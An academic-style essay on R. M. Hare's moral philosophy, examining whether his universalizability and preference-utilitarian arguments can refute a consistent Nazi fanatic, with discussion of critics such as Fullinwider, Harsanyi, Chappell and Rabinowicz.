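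In his early paper on universalizability, Hare called judgements that depend on names "e-type" and those that do not "u-type". As Coetzee reports, he argued against the philosopher Ernest Gellner that one can in principle turn an e-type judgement into a u-type one. For example, one first replaces "Germany" with "any country like Germany", and then spells out the likeness. Hare saw that the second step is difficult, because our language may lack general words for all the respects that matter.

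The difficulty seems to be practical. The Nazi could write a very long description of the religion, customs and ancestry he has in mind without mentioning Judaism by name. To test whether the description really states his ideal, one can ask him whether an imagined people on a distant planet, who match the Jews in every quality but have no historical connection with them, should die as well.

If he says no, his ideal was about a particular people after all, and the requirement excludes it. If he says yes, he has a universal principle, which is easy for him to accept because he will never meet these people and gives up nothing by condemning them.

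A racial ideal can therefore pass Hare's test, though not every racist's ideal does. Someone loyal to Germany or Hitler in particular fails unless he would transfer his loyalty to any country or leader of the same description. Many actual Nazis were probably loyal in this narrower way. Burros's "sacred leader" was one man, and it is hard to imagine Burros saying the same of an exact likeness of Hitler who led another nation. The rule against names probably disqualifies more real Nazis than the demand that they accept their own deaths, but it does not disqualify the Nazi Hare described.

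### Why rarity does not answer the objection

Even if Hare was right and only one Nazi in ten thousand would ask to be sent to Buchenwald, that would not answer the objection, which was that a person can use "ought" correctly, know all the facts, make no mistake in reasoning, and still conclude that the Jews should die. One consistent description of such a person is enough to establish this, even if he does not exist. Similarly, the statement that all prime numbers are odd is false even though there is only one even prime.

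The number of fanatics can also change. How much people value their own lives compared with an ideal depends partly on their upbringing and what they hear every day. A government that taught children from infancy to put racial purity above their own survival might produce many fanatics. "Ought" would mean what it means now, but Hare's argument would fail against most of the people who used the word. He might still call them badly educated, but he could not accuse them of a logical error.

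The claim that fanatics are rare among people who are *clear-headed and informed* also becomes trivial if we decide that anyone who still wants to exterminate the Jews cannot have thought clearly or imagined the victims properly, because clear-headed fanatics are then impossible by definition. Hare did not do this in 1963, since he allowed that the Nazi can face the facts and still reply that he too should be killed. But Hare then needs a test of clear-headedness that does not depend on the person's answer, and historical records rarely contain enough information to apply one. We do not know what Klein or Burros would have said after long, calm and well-informed reflection.

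### In defence of a modest method

Hare did not claim in *Freedom and Reason* to prove that Nazism is wrong from premises that every rational being must accept. He claimed to have a method that works on people as they mostly are. Judged by that aim, he did well. He could explain, as the emotivists could not easily do, how a speaker may have to give up a view because of what he himself believes and wants, without anyone having tricked or bullied him into it. (The forged proof is an exception, and it is perhaps telling that Hare turned to a deception at the point where honest argument was weakest.)

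The method also rules out many of the Nazi's defences before it fails. By the time Hare gives up on him, the Nazi can no longer cite a myth about German blood, exempt his own family, or appeal to his country's greatness. He has to say that he wants people dead for their ancestry, that he has no further reason, and that he would want it for his own children, a position few political movements have used to recruit members.

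The rarity of fanatics does matter in practice, because a handful of them cannot run a state. They need clerks, soldiers and, if there are elections, voters, most of whom have ordinary attachments to their own lives and families. If Hare is right about such people, a movement like Nazism can win their help only by misinforming them or keeping them from imagining its victims. Anyone who prevents this does something useful, even if he never converts a fanatic. Klein's medical talk and the search for a more "surgical" way of killing are consistent with this, and they also suggest how easily a regime can give its ordinary helpers the evasions they need.

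An argument that nobody could consistently resist is a lot to demand. Logic provides no such argument against someone who refuses to expect the future to resemble the past, yet we do not usually conclude that science is a matter of taste. But this comparison only partly helps Hare, because a man who expected bread to poison him and stones to feed him would soon die, while a fanatic with an army may prosper. Hare himself did not stay content with the modest view, and by 1972 he was arguing that the fanatic, too, fails to weigh something he ought to weigh.

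## The Nazi outnumbered by his victims: counting and weighing desires

### The judge and the criminal

Hare already had a reason to weigh desires in *Freedom and Reason*, from a case that does not involve fanatics. A judge is about to send a burglar to prison. If he reasons as the creditor B did, he notices that his judgement commits him to "Let someone send me to prison" for a case in which he is the burglar. He does not want to go to prison, so he has to withdraw the judgement, and so does every other judge who does not want to go to prison. Kant had used the same case against the Golden Rule in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, remarking that a criminal could use the rule to argue with the judge who sentences him.

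Hare answered that the judge has thought about too few people. B's dispute with A concerned only the two of them, but a burglar who goes free may rob someone else, and his release may encourage other burglars. The judge has to imagine himself in their victims' places too, and he does not want to be burgled, just as he does not want to go to prison.

This changes the method considerably. A single refusal was enough to defeat B, but the judge cannot accept the sentence when he imagines himself as the burglar, or the release when he imagines himself as the next householder. If one refusal were still enough, he would have to reject both judgements. To decide, he has to ask how much he would mind each outcome and how many people would be in each position, which means comparing the strengths of different people's desires and adding them up.

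The creditor's case also looks less simple now, because B might say that nobody will lend to the poor unless lenders can imprison defaulters. If that is true, his treatment of A affects every poor person who needs a loan, and B's own horror of prison is no longer enough to decide whether he should imprison A.

### Everybody to count for one

Hare thought that universalizability also determines how the judge should add up people's desires. In a passage of *Freedom and Reason* that Gale quotes, he calls the old utilitarian maxim "Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" a corollary of universalizability. He explains that everyone is entitled to equal consideration, so anyone who says that two people ought to be treated differently must cite some difference between them.

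The explanation is weaker than the maxim. A judge who follows the maxim gives the burglar's wish to stay out of prison the same weight as an equally strong wish of the householder's. A judge who only has to cite a difference may decide that the burglar's wishes count for half because he is a burglar, and accept that his own wishes would count for half if he became one.

The Nazi can easily cite a difference, since he already does. In 1963 Hare did not try to use the maxim against him and admitted that a consistent Nazi could not be refuted. During the 1970s Hare came to think that the maxim, properly applied, defeats nearly every fanatic.

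### A desire stronger than a hundred lives

The first step was Hare's short reply to R. S. Katz's paper "Liberals, Fanatics and Not-So-Innocent Bystanders". The reply appeared in 1970 in a volume of *Jowett Papers*, according to Burgess-Jackson's *R. M. Hare (Richard Mervyn Hare) An Annotated Bibliography*. Hare had previously said that very few people would hold to a fanatical ideal if they thought clearly. He now added that even a man who did would need an extraordinarily strong desire for his ideal to prevail, because it would have to outweigh the desires of all the people he meant to harm. Hare thought a desire that strong was practically impossible.

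Suppose that 100 Jews live in a town, and that each wants to go on living with a strength of 1,000. Fifty Nazis in the town each want the Jews dead with a strength of 1,500. Each Nazi also wants to live with a strength of 1,000, so he wants the Jews dead more than he wants to live. He is a fanatic in Hare's sense, and he would agree that he should die if he turned out to be a Jew.

The fifty Nazis' desires add up to 75,000 and those of their victims to 100,000, so the Nazis lose. A single Nazi would need a desire of more than 100,000 to win, a hundred times as strong as anybody's wish to live. (All this assumes that one can measure different people's desires on a common scale, as Hare's argument does too.)

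Once everyone's desires are added together, the fanatic's readiness to die no longer protects him from Hare's argument. When he says "All right, kill me too", he weighs his ideal only against his own life. He passes the reversal test, but his ideal may still be weaker than the combined desire of a hundred people to live.

Hare (1972) returned to the problem of the fanatic in *Wrongness and Harm*, first given as an Oxford address in 1970. In "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", read in 1974 and published in 1976, he accepted that in the practically impossible case where a Nazi's desire to be rid of the Jews outweighed all their suffering, the Nazi ought to have what he wanted. Hare thought that nobody was ever likely to meet a fanatic of such "heroic stature". He could hardly avoid the conclusion, since a Nazi who loses only because his desire is too weak would win if it were strong enough.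 In 1963 Hare had admitted only that he could not show such a man to be wrong, but his theory now implied that the man would be right.

### The Nazi as judge and as one of the parties

"Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism" also gives Hare's full argument for adding up desires. When I make a moral judgement, he says, I prescribe for every situation exactly like the present one, whichever role I might have in it. Since I might be any of the people involved, he concludes that I must give their equal interests equal, positive weight. A harm to one person then counts the same as an equal harm to another, and I do best by everyone taken together if I maximize total benefits, as the classical principle of utility requires.

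Hare borrows a device from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis to make the addition vivid. I imagine occupying the place of each person affected, one after another in random order, with that person's desires, and I ask what I wish, all in all, to be done. Hare adds that these should be the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused, so a wish that rests on a mistake does not count as it stands.

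This is the *ideal observer test*, in which one treats the desires of everybody concerned as if they belonged to one person and acts on the strongest total. Hare noted that his theory was close to ideal observer theories and to the theory of John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their future place in society from them. Hare claimed that he could reach the same impartiality from the logic of the moral words, without the veil.

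When this test is applied to Karl the Nazi and his neighbour David, Karl has two roles, since he makes the decision and is also one of the people it affects. As the person deciding, he has to set aside all his present desires, including his ideals, which Hare now counts as desires. As an affected party, he gets his ideal back, but it has only the weight of a desire of that strength, and it would have the same weight if David held it instead.

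In *Freedom and Reason*, the fanatic placed his ideal above everyone's interests, and Hare had no common measure with which to dispute that ranking. In his later account, however highly Karl ranks his ideal, the ranking shows only how strong one of his desires is. Hare wrote with some relief that he could deal with the fanatic "in an agreeably clear way" after so much trouble in the past. The only fanatic who still worried him was one whose desire outweighed all the desires it would frustrate, and Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had wanted anything so intensely.

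Karl may think it odd for Hare to measure the strength of his desire. He wants the Jews to die because he thinks a world without them would be better, and he would say it would still be better if he stopped wanting it. But the liberal could say the same about tolerance, and Hare gives the liberal's ideal no special weight either.

### Archangels and ordinary people

It is still hard to believe that a Nazi with a strong enough desire ought to have what he wants. Hare answers that the ordinary person's disbelief is no evidence against his theory, and he supports this by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking.

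Level-1 principles are the ones people use every day, often under stress and with little information. They have to be simple enough to teach to children, but they are more than rules of thumb, because a well-brought-up person feels repugnance at breaking them. Level-2 thinking is the thinking of someone who has unlimited time, knows all the facts and is in no danger of deceiving himself. Its principles can be as specific as the case requires, and the thinker simply looks for the action that best satisfies everyone's desires.

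Hare imagines an archangel who is always capable of level-2 thinking and has ordinary children to bring up. He would implant firm general principles in them rather than teach them to calculate for each choice, because they would get the calculations wrong, usually in their own favour. He would choose the principles whose general acceptance brings people's actions closest to what he would prescribe. He would also teach the children, as far as they were able, to think as he does, so that they could choose between conflicting principles, cope with very unusual cases, and improve the principles they pass on to their own children.

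In choosing the principles, he weights each possible case by how likely it is to happen, so a case that will almost certainly never arise has almost no influence on the choice. People who have grown up with good principles will therefore be horrified at the idea of giving the heroic Nazi what he wants. Hare thinks they are better people for being horrified, but he also thinks their horror is no guide to a case their principles were not designed for.

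Hare deals with the sadist in a similar way. Critics complained that utilitarians give weight to a sadist's wish to torture, when it deserves none. Hare replied that giving it weight does no harm in practice, because the victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys the torture, the sadist can often find substitute pleasures or even a cure, and allowing the torture would have enormous side-effects.

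If a critic relies only on his sense of outrage, Hare's reply is fair, because intuitions may well be unreliable about a man who wants something a hundred times as much as other people want to live. But Hare still held that the archangel, who has no need of simple principles, would let the heroic Nazi have his way and would be right to do so.

The fanatic objection also does not rest on intuition, since it concerns what the logic of "ought" excludes. Hare allowed fantastic cases at level 2 and said that philosophers sometimes need them to illustrate purely logical points, so by his own rule an improbable Nazi is a proper example.

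### The town of mild fanatics

Hare's claim that nobody could have a strong enough desire is about the intensity of one person's desire, not the number of people who share it. Suppose the town from the earlier example has no committed Nazis, but 60,000 of its residents would rather the 100 Jews were dead, each with a strength of 2. These residents are not fanatics in Hare's sense, because each of them wants to live 500 times as much as he wants the town free of Jews. But their desires add up to 120,000, which is more than their victims' 100,000.

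| | 50 fanatics | 60,000 mild fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each one's wish that the 100 Jews die | 1,500 | 2 |
| Total strength of that wish | 75,000 | 120,000 |
| Total strength of the victims' wish to live | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Would each accept his own death if he were a Jew? | Yes | No |
| Result of the reversal test | Does not rule out the killing | Rules it out |
| Result of adding up desires | The killing is wrong | The killing ought to happen |

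The last two rows give opposite results. In 1963 Hare could have answered each of the 60,000 separately, since none of them could sincerely prescribe his own death, but he had no answer to the fifty. When he adds up desires, he can answer the fifty, but his theory then supports the 60,000.

Hare cannot avoid this problem by forbidding whatever fails either test. The judge would fail the reversal test whenever he sentenced a burglar, and Hare turned to counting desires so that judges could pass such sentences.

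In general, if *n* people want *v* others dead, their desires outweigh the victims' when each one's wish is stronger than *v*/*n* times a victim's wish to live. Here the fraction is 1/600. In Germany in 1933, fewer than one person in a hundred was Jewish. If everyone else had shared the ideal, each person's wish would have had to be about a hundredth as strong as a victim's to prevail. Many Germans did not share it, but a large majority with a weak hatred of a small minority is not far-fetched, and an archangel choosing principles for Europe would have had to give that case considerable weight.

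Hare could reply that the invented numbers leave too much out. The victims have friends and relatives, other minorities will wonder whether they are next, and people who have killed a hundred neighbours may find the next killing easier. He could add that a mild dislike of Jews often depends on false beliefs and would disappear if the person were fully informed. These replies are good and probably settle most real cases. But they make the verdict against the killing depend on facts about the town, and someone can always suppose a majority large enough to outweigh them.

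He might also recommend changing the desire instead of satisfying it, as he suggested for sadists. If the town's schools and newspapers could persuade the 60,000 to stop caring who lives there, the Jews could live without frustrating anyone's desires. A utilitarian who counted only pleasure would have an even easier solution, since he could hide the Jews and tell the 60,000 that the Jews were dead.

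Hare could not accept the lie as a solution. He held that frustrating someone's desire harms him even if he never finds out, and even if he is dead. In one of his examples, a dying man's friends promise to look after his children and then ignore the promise. For the same reason, a resident who wants the Jews dead does not get what he wants just by believing that they are dead. His wish counts even if he lives far away and will never meet them or hear what became of them. Counting such desires lets Hare explain why it is wrong to break the promise to the dying man, but it also gives weight to the desires of a great many people whose lives the victims hardly affect.

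### Neutral between roles, but not between interests

Everything so far assumes that Karl has to add up desires. Robert Fullinwider, who named the reversal test, the exchange test and the ideal observer test, denied that he does in a 1977 article on fanaticism and Hare's moral theory. He argued that universalizability yields principles neutral between *roles*, but the ideal observer test requires principles neutral between *interests*.

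A principle is neutral between roles if it prescribes the same thing no matter who occupies which role. It is neutral between interests if it also favours no kind of interest over another of equal strength. The principle "people of a certain ancestry should die, whatever they want" is neutral between roles because it makes no exception for Karl, but it is not neutral between the interests of people with that ancestry and those of everyone else.

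One can write the difference as a formula. Let *u* be the strength of the desires that an outcome satisfies for a person, and let *w* be the weight that a principle gives to people in that person's role. The principle then ranks outcomes by the total

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Hare sets every weight at 1. Karl may set the weight at 1/10 for anyone with Jewish ancestry and at 1 for everyone else. If Karl and David trade places completely, the low weight goes with the ancestry, and the total stays the same. Karl's weighting therefore meets the requirement of universalizability as well as Hare's. In the town with fifty fanatics, Karl's weighting reduces the victims' total from 100,000 to 10,000, so the fanatics' 75,000 outweighs it.

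Karl can even take the exchange test without changing his mind. He imagines being David, with David's longing to live, and prescribes that people should disregard that longing in such a case. He has described the case correctly and made no exception in his own favour. He would have to give the longing its full weight only if he had already accepted that equal desires count equally. The liberal takes the ideal observer test willingly because he accepts this principle, but it is the point on which he and the Nazi disagree.

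Hare's 1976 argument has a gap at its first step, where he infers that if I prescribe for every role I might occupy, I give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. A person may prescribe for every role he might occupy and still prescribe that some roles come first. Hare also claims that the weight is positive because I might be any of these people myself. This is plausible for somebody who cares at all about what happens to him in each role, but Karl can accept it, since 1/10 is a positive weight.

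Hare would say that Karl can favour one role only because he is still relying on his own present desires, which anyone making a moral decision has to set aside. But it is not clear why Karl must set them all aside. Universalizability forbids him to favour himself just because he is Karl, so it is reasonable to ask him to set aside his wish for David's house, which would benefit him in particular. But his ideal gives him no such advantage, and he applies it to himself as strictly as to David.

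Hare saw that someone who has set aside every desire may have no basis for deciding. His answer was that the decision depends on the desires of the people affected, since in their places I would have those desires and want them satisfied. The decision-maker therefore keeps one wish, which is to satisfy whatever desires he would have in each place. A prudent man has a similar wish about his own future. Coetzee, who found the same comparison with prudence behind the trumpeter's compromise, objects that it requires the decision-maker to regard the other people as himself. If Karl were going to live all the lives in the town one after another, he would have good reason to care about each of them. But he will live only one, and Hare has not shown that Karl would contradict himself by taking that into account.

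Thomas Nagel later raised a similar objection in a review of Hare's *Moral Thinking*. He thought that what one is prepared to prescribe universally does not logically follow from what one wants to happen universally. A person may instead ask what anybody would have reason to do in the situation, and some possible answers let him give extra weight to his own concerns, while others count only some of other people's interests.

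Narveson (1978) defended Hare a year after Fullinwider's article appeared, in *Liberalism, utilitarianism, and fanaticism: R. M. Hare defended*. A defender of Hare could ask Karl where he gets his weights. The fraction 1/10 is not a fact in the way that the townspeople's desires and their strengths are, and it seems to express only Karl's own hostility to Jews. Hare has already counted that hostility as the desire of an affected party. If Karl also uses it to reduce the weight of his victims' desires, he counts it twice, which nobody else in the town is allowed to do with their own desires.

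This would be a serious charge if Karl wanted both, but he can give up the first count. He never asked anyone to treat his ideal as one desire among others, and he would gladly leave it out of the sum if he could set the weights. He can also ask where Hare got *his* weights. The town's facts no more establish that everyone's desire counts as 1 than that some people's count as 1/10. Equal weighting is a much better principle, and most people would choose it, but a defence of Hare has to show that Karl contradicts himself by rejecting it.

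### Leaving malevolent desires out

Someone who accepts adding up desires may still deny that those of the 60,000 should prevail. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who drew on Hare's work, proposed excluding some desires before adding up the rest. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he holds that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own preferences. He first replaces the preferences a person actually shows with those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm enough to choose well. He then excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive this correction.

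With this exclusion, if malice explains why the residents want the Jews dead, their desires count for nothing, and the victims win by 100,000 to 0 however many residents there are. The heroic Nazi loses too, though without the exclusion he might have done well by Harsanyi's standards. Harsanyi treats willingness to run great risks for a goal as a sign of how strongly someone wants it, and gives the example of a person who risks his life to escape a despotic government and get a university education. A Nazi who is ready to die for his ideal shows the same sign.

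Harsanyi justifies the exclusion by arguing that utilitarians' concern for other people comes from general goodwill and human sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards one man can oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful man remains a member of the moral community, Harsanyi says, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

Most people will find this more attractive than Hare's assurance that bad desires nearly always lose. But Hare could not adopt it without giving up his claim, which he had insisted on since 1963, that he relied on the logic of "ought" and put no moral principle into it. The form of a desire doesn't show whether it is malicious, since a wish that somebody should suffer can be stated in universal terms like any other. Excluding it requires a moral judgement that such wishes deserve no weight, which Karl rejects. Harsanyi can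 appeal to goodwill because he isn't trying to persuade people who have none. He also admitted in a note that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had earlier distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, offered no clear formal criterion for doing so, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

It is also uncertain whether the exclusion covers Karl. Perhaps he bears the Jews no malice, and would be sorry about David, whom he likes. He thinks that the world would be better without people of that ancestry, and he would say the same of himself if he had it. Widening the rule to exclude every desire about how other people's lives should go, whatever the motive, would certainly exclude Karl's ideal, but it would also exclude the dying man's wish that his children should not starve. A narrower rule, against desires that other people should come to harm, would exclude Karl's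 ideal and keep the dying man's wish. It might also exclude the householder's wish to see a burglar in prison, unless one adds that some harms are just.

Hare included the Nazi's desire in the sum and trusted that the opposing desires would outweigh it. But he still lacked a reason that Karl would have to accept for giving David's desires as much weight as Karl's own.

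## The Nazi who fully imagines being his victim

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare looks for that reason in what it takes to know another person's wants. Karl had proposed to count David's wish to live at a tenth of its strength. Hare argues that Karl cannot choose how much weight to give it. If Karl really knows how much David wants to live, he acquires an equally strong wish of his own, and he has to weigh it as he does his other wishes.

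### From knowing a preference to having one

In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon reconstructs the argument of the whole book in eleven steps. The part that bears on the fanatic is roughly as follows, in the first person because each moral thinker has to go through it for himself.

1. If I judge that I ought to do something to another person, I prescribe it for every case with the same universal properties, including one in which I have that person's place, character and desires.
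2. To judge rationally I have to know the relevant facts, which include what everyone concerned prefers, and how strongly.
3. If I know that someone prefers, with a certain strength, that I not do this to him, I know that I would have the same preference, equally strong, in exactly his position.
4. The word "I" is partly prescriptive. When I think of the person in that position as *me*, I take his side.
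5. So I cannot fully know what I would prefer in his position without now having an equally strong preference about what should happen to me there.
6. My moral judgement has to be the same for the actual case and the imagined ones, so I have to bring together my preferences about all of them.
7. All these preferences are mine, so I balance them as I would balance conflicting wishes about my own affairs, and the greater total strength wins.
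8. I therefore judge that people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone concerned.

Step 3 is familiar from the exchange test, which already asked Karl to imagine David's position together with David's desires. Step 5 is new, and though Hare gave it no name, philosophers now use Allan Gibbard's, the *conditional reflection principle*. Hare was content with Gibbard's account of his argument, writing that Gibbard "gets me right", as Daskal (2019) notes in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*. The remark comes from *Hare and Critics* (1988), a volume of essays on *Moral Thinking* with Hare's comments.

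Hare took the principle to be a conceptual truth, and step 4 is his reason for thinking so. He held that "I" is "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". Suppose someone is mistreating a man who hates it, and you ask me how I feel about being put in that man's position immediately, with his preferences. Hare says that if I accept that he would be me, I now have the same aversion to the treatment as he has. When I call him "I", I both identify him and express concern for his preferences.

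### The car and the bicycle

Hare's example is a motorist who can park only if he moves another person's bicycle. The cyclist mildly prefers that he leave it alone. Hare gives no figures, but suppose that the motorist wants to move the bicycle with a strength of 5 and the cyclist objects with a strength of 2. Once the motorist fully knows about the objection, he also wants, with a strength of 2, that the bicycle stay put in an imagined case in which he is the cyclist. He has to make one judgement for both the actual and the imagined case, and since 5 is more than 2, he judges that he ought to move it. If the cyclist had a bad back and dreaded fetching the bicycle, and so objected with a strength of 7, the motorist would have to leave it where it was.

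Hare compares this with a case in which the motorist owns the bicycle. Moving it would be a moderate nuisance and failing to park would be a great one, so he would naturally move it. Hare thinks full knowledge turns a conflict between two people into an ordinary conflict like this within one person.

Karl can go through the same steps. Suppose his desire that David, David's wife and their two children die has a strength of 15, and each family member's desire to live has a strength of 10. Karl's own desire to live also has a strength of 10, which is weaker than his desire for their deaths, so he is a fanatic in Hare's sense. When he fully knows what the family want, he acquires four preferences against the killing, each with a strength of 10. His preferences now total 15 in favour and 40 against, so he has to judge that he ought to leave them alone.

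As in the 1970s, Hare gives Karl's ideal no more weight than any other preference of the same strength. On Hare's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, letting the ideal override stronger or more widespread preferences would be a kind of egoism. Hare's complaint is that Karl gives one preference extra weight merely because it is his own, though it sounds odd to call someone who is offering to die an egoist.

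If David lived alone, however, Karl's 15 would outweigh David's 10, and the argument would imply that Karl should kill him. This does not depend on the particular numbers, because a fanatic wants his ideal more than he wants to live. His desire for the ideal therefore always outweighs a single victim's wish to live, if that wish is no stronger than the fanatic's own. Hare would have to appeal again to the effects of the killing on other people.

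### The pure fanatic

In chapter 10 of *Moral Thinking*, Hare distinguishes fanatics who cannot or will not think critically in the way his archangel does from the *pure fanatic*, who does. For example, a doctor who has learned that doctors must preserve life might keep a dying man alive in agony, against the man's wishes, and refuse to consider whether the rule suits the case. (According to Lebon, Hare's chapter mentions keeping suffering people alive against their wishes.) Hare's argument will not move this doctor, but he is not a counterexample to it, because he has not gone through its steps. The pure fanatic knows everything, has gone through the steps, and still keeps his ideal.

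If Hare's argument is sound, a pure fanatic can never disagree with a utilitarian. When the fanatic's ideal is strong enough to outweigh everything on the other side, the utilitarian agrees with him. If it is weaker and he still insists on it, he must have missed a step in the argument. In 1963 Hare had said that clear-headed fanatics were rare. Hare is now committed to saying that they are impossible, except for those whose ideals outweigh everything on the other side and those who give up making moral judgements.

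Sobel points out in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism* that the argument implies archangels would never disagree in their moral judgements. In *Sorting Out Ethics* (1997), Hare called moral judgements objective, meaning that any rational thinker who had the non-moral facts would have to agree to them. He did not believe in moral facts, so he could not explain this agreement by saying that everyone would discover the same ones.

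Unlike Hare, philosophers who believe in moral facts can allow ideal thinkers to disagree about what is right, just as excellent historians with the same evidence may disagree about the past. If even one archangel remained a Nazi because of an outweighed ideal, Hare would not have objectivity in his own sense.

### What I would want and what I do want

Chappell (2008), in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, attacks the argument at step 5 by separating two statements:

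- In situation S, I would want P.
- I now want P to happen if I am ever in situation S.

Karl can accept the first and reject the second. He can say that if he were David he would feel terribly wronged and would oppose the Nazis, but that he would then be misguided and nobody should give his wishes any weight. Beliefs allow the same separation. I can imagine believing that the earth is flat without now believing that it is flat in the imagined case.

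Chappell at first accused Hare of confusing the two statements, then added a correction. Hare had distinguished them carefully. In *Freedom and Reason* he relied on the difference when he warned against asking the creditor what he *would* say as a debtor. But by 1981 he thought that nobody could fully appreciate the first statement without coming to accept the second.

Knowing what we would want in some situation does not always seem to make us want it now for that situation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, observes that if he had a sadistic disposition he would wish to cause pain, but that knowing this does not make him want his sadistic self to cause any. Chappell similarly says that, when he imagines himself as a racist, he would want to meet a greater variety of people, in the hope that this would change his attitudes.

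Hare might answer that neither philosopher has imagined the preference vividly enough. But he could hardly say this of a recovered gambler who has asked her bank not to give her money if the craving returns, because she had the craving for years and remembers it exactly.

Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle. Perhaps I need not endorse an imagined preference if I now judge it corrupt or irrational, and perhaps the principle is a requirement of rationality for people who trust their own judgement, not a conceptual truth. The qualification is harmless in most everyday cases, but Karl would use it to dismiss David's resistance, which he considers the kind of preference nobody should endorse. To stop him, Hare would need a standard for calling preferences corrupt that did not come from anyone's ideals.

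Peter Singer argued in *Hare and Critics* that the lack of such a standard counts against the fanatic. As a non-cognitivist, Hare did not think moral judgements state facts. If there are no moral facts, no ideal is intrinsically superior to anyone else's preferences, and Karl cannot claim that his ideal should prevail because it is true.

Chappell, who reports the argument, grants this but replies that Karl never needed to make the claim. For a non-cognitivist, preferences do not need justifying. Karl can prefer that others thwart certain wishes, even in a case where he has those wishes himself.

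I think Chappell is right, because Singer's argument also applies to the liberal. It leaves Karl's ideal with no special authority, but it also leaves equal weighting with no authority over other ways of weighting.

A reader of Chappell's post, commenting as Dom, proposed that a prescription is universaliz*able* only if everyone it affects could endorse it. Karl's prescription fails this test because David cannot endorse his own murder. But a judge's prescription may fail it too, since a burglar may be unable to endorse his sentence. Chappell objected that, for a non-cognitivist, this stronger reading just restates preference utilitarianism, the conclusion Hare was supposed to be proving.

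### Two wishes about the same case

Hare has a better answer to the gambler example. He can say that she does want the bank to pay out if the craving returns, but that she has a stronger preference about the same case, which is to keep her savings. On this reading, the conditional reflection principle gives her only one of her preferences about the case, and she may want something else overall.

This makes the principle easier to believe, but it also helps Karl. Full knowledge gives him a wish of strength 10 that David should live in the imagined case where Karl is David. But his ideal is that people with Jewish ancestry should die in every case, whoever they are, so he also has a wish of strength 15 that David should die in that case. He can feel David's longing at full strength and still prescribe the killing, because his wish that David should die is stronger.

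The totals change as well. Hare counts Karl's ideal once, as the preference of the person in Karl's role, and so gets 15 against 40. But there are five cases, one for each person whose place Karl might have, and Karl's ideal is a wish about all of them. Counting it in each case gives 75 against 40.

Hare would object that Karl is counting his own ideal five times and each victim's wish only once. He would say that a critical thinker must count his own ideals only as one party's preference. Karl had already asked why he must set aside an ideal that gives him no advantage, and the new principle provides no reason. Under that principle, what a person *now* wants for an imagined case counts, and Karl now wants David dead in that case.

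Karl could also grant that his preferences favour David but deny that they settle what he prescribes. Hare treated a prescription as the expression of a preference. Rabinowicz mentions Michael Bratman's distinction between desires and intentions as a reason to doubt this. People often intend to do things they would much rather not do, such as having a tooth out, and Karl may likewise prescribe that he be killed if he were in David's position, although he dreads it.

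Hare thought that people cannot keep a critical distance from the preferences they would have in another position. Daskal is unsure whether they can. He defends a restricted version of Hare's argument that still constrains moral judgements in important ways but does not by itself lead to utilitarianism.

### Napoleon at Waterloo

It is uncertain how much Hare can derive from the prescriptive element in "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the case of Napoleon, who very much wanted to win at Waterloo. Suppose I judge that all men like Napoleon ought to lose their battles. I then have to prescribe losing for a case in which I am Napoleon and would want to win.

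If calling the Nazi "I" means siding with him completely, I cannot prescribe his defeat in the case where I am him, and so I cannot prescribe defeat for all men like him. This gives everyone a veto, so that Karl could not prescribe David's death, but David could not prescribe that the police stop Karl either, because in one of the cases David is Karl and does not want to be stopped.

Hare needs a weaker kind of identification, in which I must give Napoleon's wish some weight, but no more than an equally strong wish in any other role. This would lead to equal weighting, and the encyclopedia asks how Hare can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads there. It is hard to see how he could, because even if the word "I" commits Karl to siding with David to some extent, it does not seem to fix the extent, and Karl was always willing to count David's wish at a tenth.

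It is also unclear how a fact about David's wishes can commit Karl to any prescription. Hare had always denied that an imperative follows from facts alone. To stay consistent, he says that anyone who supposes "I am David" thereby prescribes that David's preferences be satisfied in that case, other things being equal.

But then Karl need not make the supposition in those words. Universalizability lets him prescribe for all the cases in the third person, by saying that the man in David's position should die even if that man is the one other people call Karl. He has left out no fact, just as someone who lists all of a knife's features but declines to call it good has left out no fact about the knife.

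So if "that man would be me" is purely factual, Karl can accept it without wanting anything as a result. If it is partly prescriptive, he can know all the facts and still not accept it. Sobel thinks Hare's theory would gain a great deal if the argument worked, but he rejects it for a related reason. He denies that Hare's premises are true just because of what "ought" and "I" mean when people deliberate.

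### Could Karl have been David?

Zeno Vendler, another contributor to *Hare and Critics*, doubted that there is a separate case in which Karl is David. He argued that the "I" is only an empty frame of consciousness, not something that could move from one body into another. On this view, when Karl imagines having all of David's thoughts and feelings, he represents David's actual experiences and views the actual situation from David's perspective.

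Hare replied that the situations do differ. In his view I can truthfully say "I might be Napoleon", and if I were, the world would be a different one from ours, though with the same universal properties. He even thought that people could suppose themselves to be stoves or trees, though he saw no point in it, because nobody can care about his own fate as a stove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his usual common sense would have permitted something more modest, such as imagining what it was like to be Napoleon. But Hare needed a case in which the prescription applies to *me*.

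Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view attractive but argues that it would ruin Hare's argument. The conditional reflection principle is plausible because people care about themselves, even in hypothetical circumstances, and the self each person cares about is a definite person, not an empty frame of consciousness. If Karl only takes up David's perspective, he sees clearly that David is terrified, but his concern for himself does not require him to share David's preference. He may pity David, but it would not be a logical mistake if he didn't.

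### Preferences that never meet

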